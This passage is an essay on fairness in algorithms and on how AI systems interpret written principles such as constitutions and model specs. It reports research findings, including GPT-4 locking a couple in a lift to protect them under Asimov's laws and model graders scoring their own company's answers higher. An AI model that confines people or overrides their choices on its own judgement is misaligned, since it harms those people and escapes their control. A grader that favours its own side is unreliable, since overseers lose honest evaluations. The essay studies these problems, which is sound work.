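Cost was a reasonable label if the programme existed to save money, which was part of its purpose, so the original choice was not simply a technical mistake. Choosing a label meant deciding what the programme was for, as the town had to do for the clinic's appointments. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable and well-measured variable. Such a check can show that cost tracks the use of medical care, but not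 that use is an acceptable substitute for need when some patients find care harder to get.

### What happened afterwards

The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports that two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, in October 2019. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database, Optum said it appreciated the research but called the conclusion "misleading". It said health systems were meant to use cost as one of many pieces of information, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise.

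Obermeyer and colleagues had already looked at what doctors did with the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each band of scores, at the same rates, and 26.9 per cent if it had enrolled those in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions. Doctors knew their patients and were free to depart from the score, but they corrected very little of the disparity. Judgement in particular cases may therefore not make up for a poor choice of measure.

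The federal government later published a more general rule, in May 2024, that prohibits discrimination through the tools health providers use to support decisions about patients (Federal Register, 2024). The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that providers had to comply by 1 May 2025, but changes in policy and a reorganisation of the health department had made enforcement less certain.

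In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) found that the problem lies in the choice of inputs as well as the label. They used artificial data released by Obermeyer's team to train two models to predict cost. One used 150 pieces of information, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 about current health. The second model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

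More information normally improves a prediction, but here it improved the prediction of the wrong thing. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. Including the neighbourhood therefore makes a model better at predicting arrests and can make it worse at predicting crime. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, leaving out a piece of information improves the prediction of the true outcome (here, crime) if, after accounting for the remaining information, it is related to the label (arrests) in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. To use this test, engineers need some idea of how the label and the true outcome differ,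 but they usually cannot observe the true outcome.

A test called AEquity may help identify a biased label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies it to the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. It reports that 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the data, were enough to identify the least biased label. Such a test can keep a hospital from training on a bad label for years, but it can compare only the labels that someone has thought to collect.

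### Treating similar people similarly

Computer scientists had met the problem of choosing a measure in a more general form some years earlier. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined a fair system as one that treats similar people similarly. Let x and y be two people, and let M(x) and M(y) be their chances of each possible decision. The system is fair if, for every pair,

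D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

D measures how differently the system treats the two people, and d measures how different they are for the purpose of the task. If the decision is whether to give someone a place in a programme, D is the difference between their chances of getting one.

Suppose two patients each have five chronic conditions. One cost her insurer $20,000 last year and the other, who rarely manages to see a specialist, cost $11,000. If the hospital measures similarity by cost and counts a gap of $30,000 as a distance of 1, the distance between the two patients is 0.3. It may then give the first patient an 80 per cent chance of a place and the second a 50 per cent chance. If the hospital instead measures similarity by the number of conditions, the distance is 0 and their chances must be equal.

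This is a precise version of "treat like cases alike", and it also needs a standard of likeness from outside. Dwork and colleagues said the standard had to be specific to each task, and suggested that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one. They also wanted it to be public, so that people could debate and improve it. Even with a good standard, their condition doesn't determine whom a hospital should help. A hospital that gave every patient the same chance of treatment would satisfy it, however ill some of them were. Dwork and colleagues therefore used it as a limit on what a system may do while it pursues some other objective.

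### Fairness measures that conflict

It is hard to agree on how similar two people are, so many researchers compare groups instead. They check, for example, whether a system makes mistakes at the same rate for each group. But there are several kinds of mistake, and a system usually can't equalise all their rates across groups.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. The company that made COMPAS answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. A simple calculation shows that both claims could be true.

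Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in one group will be arrested again, and 20 of every 100 in another. A system flags 80 per cent of these people in each group. It is also equally reliable for both, since 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group are arrested again. In the first group, it therefore flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly. In the second, it flags 16 correctly and 4 wrongly. But 50 people in the first group will not be arrested again, compared with 80 in the second, so the system wrongly flags 20 per cent of such people in the first group and 5 per cent in the second.

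Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the proportion of a group who will be arrested again, m the proportion of those people whom the system misses, and v the proportion of flagged people who are arrested again. The proportion of innocent people whom it wrongly flags is

f = (1 − m) × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v.

If two groups have the same m and v but different p, their f must also differ, unless the system never wrongly flags anyone or catches nobody. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. They considered three demands: a given score must correspond to the same chance of the outcome in each group, people who will have the outcome must get the same average score in each group, and people who won't have it must also get the same average score in each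 group. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in both groups.

These proofs show that nobody can avoid choosing between measures by demanding every kind of equality at once. They do not show that justice is impossible or that the measures are equally good. Someone who thinks the worst thing a court can do is lock up a harmless person, for example, has a reason to care most about wrongly flagged people. The proofs also take the label as given. If one group has more arrests partly because the police watch it more closely, the difference in p that causes the conflict may be larger than the difference in actual offending.

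### Matching the measure to the case

*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes two steps for choosing a measure of fairness. The designers of a system first decide which conception of fairness suits the context, by asking what people need the idea of fairness for there. A court might emphasise consistent procedure, and a hospital access to care. The designers then turn that conception into a numerical measure. Reporting every available measure would not avoid the choice, because someone would still have to judge whether the results were acceptable.

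Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use bank loans to show that consequences should influence the choice of a fairness measure. In simulations from 2018, banks that had to approve the same proportion of applicants from each group sometimes lent to people who could not repay, and these defaults could leave the disadvantaged group worse off than before. This counts against using equal approval rates to measure fairness in lending, but it doesn't rule them out for benefits that can't harm the people who receive them.

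Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, go further and argue that designers should judge algorithms by their effects on people's lives, not by whether they equalise rates across groups. In their example, doctors recommend a lung cancer scan when a person's estimated risk is above 2 per cent, the point at which the expected benefit of a scan equals its expected harms, such as unnecessary biopsies. In one set of trial data, 62 per cent of white people and 74 per cent of Black people were above that threshold, compared with 35 per cent of Asian people and 36 per cent of Hispanic people. To screen 62 per cent of every group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to 1.2 per cent for Asian and Hispanic people and raise it to about 2.6 per cent for Black people. Some Black people would then miss a scan likely to help them, and some Asian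 and Hispanic people would have one likely to do them more harm than good.

If the risk estimates are accurate and 2 per cent is the right threshold for everyone, this is a good argument against equal screening rates. It assumes there are enough scans for everybody who would benefit. When a programme has too few places, designers need a principle for deciding who gets them. Coots and colleagues suggest maximising total benefit, which is the utilitarian pattern that Rawls rejected. In the example of the two policies, P and Q both produce an average of 45 healthy days, so they tie on that objective, while the better policy under maximin depends on the groups. Coots and colleagues accept that policy makers might prefer some equality between groups even at the expense of health, and ask them to acknowledge the trade-off openly.

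The choice of principle can change what engineers build as well as how they measure it. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, redesign COMPAS under six conceptions of justice. They think the existing system is closest to utilitarianism, because it estimates the harm that releasing someone might do. A utilitarian would also count the harm of detention. A system based on need would consider, for example, whether a defendant has a child to look after. On a view based on fundamental rights, which they trace to Rawls, there might be no such system, because a defendant can contest an accusation about what he did but not a calculation about what he is likely to do. Engineers who began with the maximin formula would never conclude that there should be no system, because the formula assumes that there is something to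 maximise.

A formula may also leave out part of what people object to. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) argues that measures of distribution do not capture whether people have equal standing in their society. The paper is about how AI systems portray social groups, but a system that measured only income would similarly miss what people object to in the public queue for benefits.

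### Do Rawls's principles apply to single systems?

Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, not for choosing patients. In *Justice as Fairness* he adds that they limit what associations such as firms and universities may do, but do not directly regulate how these associations run internally. On this view, a hospital does not break the difference principle by failing to maximise the benefit of its worst-off group.

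There is a good reason for the limit. Rawls's least advantaged are the people with the poorest prospects over a whole life, under all institutions together, and they may not be the people who do worst in one programme. Suppose group A lives in a wealthy suburb and has an illness that is expensive to treat, while group B is poor. If the formula measures healthy days and compares only these two groups, it selects policy P, which spends more on the wealthy patients and less on the poor ones than policy Q does. An engineer could describe this as applying the difference principle, although P gives the least advantaged people in Rawls's sense less funding and fewer healthy days than Q.

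In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, answers the objection about scope by arguing that a society's basic institutions now consist partly of technical systems. Courts, welfare offices and banks rely on software to decide whom to detain, support or lend to, so principles for those institutions also apply to the software. He concludes that these systems must be open to public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

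The reply is convincing for some systems. Obermeyer and colleagues report an industry estimate that health systems apply tools like the one they studied to about 200 million Americans a year. They also say predicting cost was standard practice among developers. A patient could not escape that practice by changing hospitals, so it affected people's prospects much as a law would. A scheduling tool that one clinic wrote for itself has no comparable effect. There is no obvious number of patients at which a tool becomes part of a society's basic institutions, so someone has to judge whether it has from what it does and how easily people can avoid it.

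Even where Gabriel is right, engineers shouldn't necessarily train each system to maximise the benefit of its own worst-off group, because Rawls judges institutions by how they work together. A sales tax may take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich and still belong to a just system, if the government spends the money on schools and benefits that more than make up for it. Likewise, the right objective for a health algorithm depends on what the rest of the health service and the tax system do for the same people. Basic liberties and fair opportunity also take priority over the difference principle, so a legislature would have to exclude some policies from Π before any maximising began.

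Gabriel's demand for public justification is easier to apply to a single system. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the cause of the disparity only because they had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and label, which companies usually keep secret. If the developers had told patients and doctors that the "risk score" predicted spending, people could have objected to that choice without agreeing on a complete theory of justice. But a legislature deciding between P and Q would also need to know which group was poor, which the healthy days in the table don't show.

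## Do AI systems guided by written principles need a way to interpret them?

To make a system follow the difference principle, engineers had to replace every term in it with a number. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work with ordinary sentences, so a developer can train one on the sentence "give priority to the applicants who are worst off" without first defining "worst off". The developer still needs a way to determine which answers follow that sentence, and usually uses another language model to do it.

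### How a written principle shapes a model

The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train a model on it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, set out the steps:

1. Researchers start with a model that follows instructions, even harmful ones, and collect its answers to harmful requests.
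2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one principle, picked at random.
3. The original model rewrites the answer to meet the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a fixed number of times, with a new principle each time.
4. Researchers train a new model on the rewritten answers and on some ordinary helpful ones.
5. The new model writes pairs of answers. A grader, which is also a language model, picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle.
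6. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

The critic in step 2 and the grader in step 5 both have to apply a general principle to a particular answer. Suppose the principle is "minimise harm", and a shop manager wants help writing a reference for an assistant who stole from the till. A grader that counts damage to someone's reputation as harm will prefer a letter that leaves out the theft. A grader that counts only physical injury will prefer the honest letter. According to He and colleagues, a model may switch unpredictably between such readings. Step 6 then trains the new model on whichever reading the grader used, and the developers may never find out which it was.

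A trained model has to interpret its principles again each time someone uses it. He and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. In the scenario, a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and a couple apparently unaware of this asked for the lobby. The model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good. Asimov's law does not rank the harm of infection against the harm of imprisonment, so the model had to rank them itself.

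### One rule and twelve readings

To measure how much a rule leaves open, He and colleagues have several interpreters judge whether the same answer complies with it. If a proportion p of them say yes, their disagreement is the entropy

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

D is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter among twelve gives about 0.41.

The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023 and tested them on real conversations with ChatGPT. Five freely available models from Alibaba, Google and Meta judged 1,000 conversations against every rule. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree in more than 85 per cent.

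Part of this disagreement may come from the test itself. Anthropic wrote its rules for comparing two answers, for example by choosing whichever does more to support freedom and equality. He and colleagues turned them into duties that every answer must meet. A grader comparing two soup recipes can call it a tie, but a grader judging one recipe has no obvious way to decide whether it supports equality.

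One remedy is to keep the rule and tell every model how to interpret it. The researchers adapted twelve strategies from the methods of American courts, such as reading a text narrowly or following its broad purpose. They used 5,000 conversations to test these strategies on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For each rule, models given no strategy disagreed the most or nearly the most. Almost any shared strategy helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Agreement does not show that the models have interpreted a rule correctly. Narrow and broad readings often lead to opposite verdicts, and models could agree equally well under either, so whoever picks the strategy is interpreting the rule for all of them.

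He and his colleagues also tried rewriting rules. A model proposed new wordings, and they kept those that reduced disagreement among twelve interpreters. The interpreters were a single model following each of the twelve strategies in turn.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
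| Privacy and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

One dissenter in every conversation would produce a score of 0.413, and one in every twelve conversations would produce a score of 0.033, so this is a large improvement. But the new wording can also require less. A soup recipe clearly passes the new rule because it doesn't promote slavery, even though it does nothing to oppose it. So would an essay on the cotton trade that never mentioned the slaves, if silence does not count as condoning. The new rule on slavery therefore fails Henry Richardson's test for narrowing a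 norm, because an answer can satisfy it without satisfying the old rule. Most of the seven people who checked the selected wordings saw no substantial change of meaning. However, He and colleagues accept that a more consistent rule may not be the one its writers intended.

### Stronger models and longer rules

These judges were fairly small models working with one sentence at a time. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three of that year's leading models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The three models judged whether answers to requests that set one value against another complied with the spec. In one request, a user with a board meeting in thirty minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that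 a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50 per cent.

Any two of the three graders agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Overall, the graders scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different readings of the same principles. They had designed the requests to be hard, so ordinary requests would probably cause less disagreement.

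Some apparent differences in how models interpret principles are only inconsistency. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, used principles that models had extracted from people's choices between pairs of answers. When two models both treated a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73 per cent of the time. Comparable agreement within a single model was only 81 per cent, so much of the disagreement would remain if everyone used the same model.

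Clifford and colleagues also compared two ways to combine the principles. A model could read the whole list and choose an answer, or each principle could count as one vote. The two methods gave the same answer 73 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent after the researchers refined the principles. The disagreements are another case of the weighting problem, since a list of principles does not include a rule for combining them. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution can be judged only together with whatever applies it.

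The best evidence for longer rules comes from *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, in which Berlin and Swanda (2026), two researchers at Cisco, wrote very detailed definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The harassment definition has more than 300 lines, including exceptions and worked examples. Two leading models disagreed about whether a conversation contained harassing material in 47 of every 1,000 conversations when they used a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.5 of every 1,000 when they used the full one. The largest improvement for any pair of models was 57-fold.

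These rates are low because most ordinary conversations contain no harassment by any definition. On a set of deliberately harmful requests, three models given the full definition of non-violent crime still disagreed in 84 of every 1,000 cases. Three people given the same document disagreed in 301 of every 1,000, partly because they relied on their own sense of what was harmful.

Berlin and Swanda then examined a sample of the 191 disagreements that remained among the leading models in ordinary conversations. In most of the sampled cases, the models cited different provisions, all of them real. A person could settle such a case only by bringing in a view of how suspicious to be of the user. The definition included an instruction about how cautious to be, but the models applied it differently.

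Agreement between models can also be misleading. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) describes a revision to a technical specification that the specification's writers had recorded as a success because models disagreed less afterwards. But the models were also following the rule less often, and they agreed more because they were ignoring it together.

### Contracts and precedents

Economists have long known that contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee every situation and it would cost too much to write down all those they can. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete in the same way. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, and a vase stands in his path. His contract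 does not mention the vase, but he walks around it because he knows that his employer would object to a broken vase and that custom and the courts would support the employer. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes does not know this and may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to draw on the customs and institutions that fill the gaps in human contracts.

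Today's language models have learned a great deal about human customs from their training text, and one would probably avoid the vase. But an incomplete contract needs more than custom to be workable. If the worker and his employer disagree about an unwritten term, a court can hear both of them and decide. A model that fills a gap in its instructions may guess correctly, but the people affected have nobody to hear their side.

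In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges and argues that developers should combine written principles with decided cases. A judge starts with a rule and looks at how earlier courts applied it. Each case clarifies the rule by resolving an ambiguity in it. When several readings fit the precedents equally well, the judge chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle, and publishes her reasons for later judges to use. Caputo thinks that training data constrains a model much as precedent constrains a judge, and that a model needs values to choose between answers when the data supports more than one.

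Caputo draws on Dworkin's theory of law and on the work of Cass Sunstein, who stresses reasoning by analogy. This kind of reasoning lets people agree about a case without agreeing on a theory. Constitutional AI resembles Dworkin's search for principles, and some researchers have developed a case-based alternative closer to Sunstein's approach.

The shop manager's reference shows why a developer might want both. Suppose the developer adds three decided cases to "minimise harm": a reference may mention a proven theft, but not a rumour of theft or an employee's illness. A grader now has much more guidance, but if the theft was proven twenty years ago, the cases alone don't determine whether the letter may mention it. The grader also needs to know why a reference may mention a proven theft. If the reason was that new employers need to know whom they can trust with money, a theft that old may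 no longer matter. If the reason was that a reference may always mention proven wrongdoing, its age makes no difference. Both reasons fit all three cases, which is the difficulty Dworkin raised about American medical care.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Both companies now rely more on judgement than on detailed rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts having a model follow clear rules with cultivating good judgement and values that it can apply in context. Anthropic says clear rules are more transparent and predictable, but it generally prefers judgement because rules cannot anticipate every situation. It keeps a few absolute limits, including a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

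Where the January 2026 document is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes it most coherent, in light of the text and the company's explanations and views on particular cases. This is close to Dworkin's method and has the same weakness, because more than one reading may be coherent.

On its current web page, Anthropic calls the constitution "the final authority" on its vision for Claude and says it aims to keep all other guidance consistent with the document. Claude also helps to train its successors. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible answers. One model's reading of the constitution can therefore influence the next model's behaviour.

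OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the company wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, and to stay faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company cut much of the detailed guidance on style and added a section on how to use context. It also updated the chain of command, under which OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

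A chain of command settles whose instructions come first, much as Rawls's priority rules settle which principle comes first. Neither helps when the conflicting requirements have the same rank. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided the Model Spec, as it stood before the October rewrite, into 405 rules and used a language model to search for conflicts between rules of equal rank. The language model reported thirteen, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error, and wants only code in reply. The model answering the user should change only what it was asked to change, but it should also produce code that runs, and it cannot do both. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began discussing the conflicts internally.

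Five conflicts among 405 rules is not many, and OpenAI can fix them by adding exceptions. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, say that OpenAI develops the Spec as it finds new cases. Caputo's argument suggests that the most useful cases to add are those on which reasonable readers disagree. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

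### Does a fair choice settle the meaning?

Somebody also has to decide which principles go into these documents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argues that people should look for fair principles that they can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to identify the true ones. He develops the idea with Geoff Keeling, a philosopher at Google, in *A Matter of Principle* (2025). They argue that "helpful, honest and harmless", a common formula for what an AI system should be, gives too little guidance when several people have claims on the same system and fails to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects. They would have developers use whatever principles emerge from a fair process, which they expect to produce a complete set that is sensitive to context.

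Laura Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, had already tried one such process on the public. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023) reported five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, each participant gathered wood in a computer game alongside three computer-controlled players. Some players had dense woodland and others had few trees. An AI assistant could work mainly in the dense woodland, which would produce the most wood overall, or help the players with the fewest trees. Only some participants knew which land they had when they chose between these principles.

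Those who did not know their position were more likely to choose helping the worst off, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Their attitudes to risk did not adequately account for the difference. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

The experiments support Rawls's idea that people care more about fairness when they don't know their own position. But in this game, the researchers had already decided what to measure and whom to compare. Everybody gathered wood, so the worst-off player was the one with the fewest trees. If the same participants fairly chose "help the worst off" as the principle for an assistant that books hospital appointments, the assistant would still have to decide whether that meant the sickest patient, the one who has waited longest or the one who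 has had the fewest years of life.

The people choosing the principles could go back behind the veil and also choose a measure, without knowing which patient they would be. This would make the interpretation as fair as the principle, and Rawls's later stages work in a similar way. But new kinds of cases would keep appearing, and each might need another decision. So Gabriel and Keeling's process could produce a complete set of principles only if it continued after the system was in use, and the participants would then be interpreting principles as well as choosing them.

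A fair process may also depend on judgement before it starts. A talk on *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues, following the philosopher John Broome, that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. Someone would have to judge how strong each claim is before running such a process.

Public participation on a larger scale has had similar difficulties. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a model, and the participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. He and colleagues complain that many of the principles were too vague to guide anyone, such as choosing the "most acceptable" answer, and that the exercise left nothing like the legislative records courts use to work out what lawmakers meant.

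In two large public discussions studied by Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, more ambiguous statements did not win broader support, even though people can accept the same words while expecting different results. The researchers measure a policy's ambiguity by asking different people, or models playing those people, whether it permits particular cases. They might ask, for example, whether a ban on using AI for homework stops a student from using it to quiz herself. If a proportion x say the policy permits a case, the score for that case is 4x(1 − x), which runs from 0 when they all agree to 1 when they split evenly. The finding about support is only a correlation, but it gives organisers a reason to ask people to vote on difficult cases as well as on general wording. The votes would then record some of what people meant by the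 principles they chose.

### Who should do the interpreting?

Developers could respond by writing fuller rules. Berlin and Swanda's results show that this can remove most disagreement about a narrow category, and anyone can read a published rule and object to it. But people had to use judgement to decide each exception in the 300-line document, and writing it took repeated testing on real conversations. "Help the worst off" covers far more than harassment, and the people who disagree about it may disagree about what they value as well as about what the words mean.

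Training a model's judgement on decided cases would help with situations that no rule mentions. Its greatest weakness is that nobody can be sure what the model has learned. Two models could agree on every training case and disagree on the next one, as the two principles about references do. Decisions may also be harder to challenge. A person who loses a benefit because of a written rule can challenge the rule, but if the decision came from a pattern learned in training, there may be no written rule to challenge, and the reasons the model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

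People who answer to the public could keep the job of interpreting the principles instead. They would be slow, and they might well be less consistent. Three people disagreed over non-violent crime far more often than three models did, and American judges proposed very different sentences for the same offender. A popular chatbot also gives far more answers than any group of people could review, so people couldn't interpret every case. But courts don't do that either. Most people apply the law to themselves, and judges hear the disputes.

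The case for keeping people in charge would hold even if models were better interpreters. *Judge AI* (2026) reviews evidence that models can interpret legal language well. When researchers asked a GPT model whether objects such as bicycles and skateboards count as vehicles, its answers matched people's reasonably closely. In another study, law professors compared answers to students' questions about contracts and preferred a model's over other professors'. Models will probably get better at this, and may already be better than many officials. But even if a barrister understands a statute better than the judge, the judge decides the case, because a legal system appointed her, requires her to give reasons and lets a higher court overturn her.

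*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) explains what can go wrong when people confuse ability with authority. If a judge asks a model whether an ambulance is a vehicle under a park's rules, the model may give one answer as though it were a fact about English. That answer can hide a view about the rule's purpose and push aside the other readings that the parties came to court to argue about. A panel of models might not help, since they may share the same assumptions. *SpecEval* (2025) also found that model graders from Google and OpenAI gave slightly higher scores to their own answers under their own company's guidelines.

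Who has the authority to interpret a principle depends on what the system does. Anthropic may decide what it wants from Claude, and a user who asks for a more cheerful poem can decide whether she got one. But this doesn't give Anthropic or Claude the right to decide who counts as worst off among a city's benefit claimants. If the city uses a model for this, it could let the model handle routine claims, publish the interpretations the model must use and have officials hear appeals. It could then add the officials' decisions to the cases that guide the model, as Caputo's comparison with courts suggests. Daniels and Sabin's conditions for rationing would fit this arrangement well. They would help the couple in the lift less, because an appeal can't give back the time they spent locked in. When an appeal can't undo the harm, someone with authority would have to settle the interpretation before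 the system acts.
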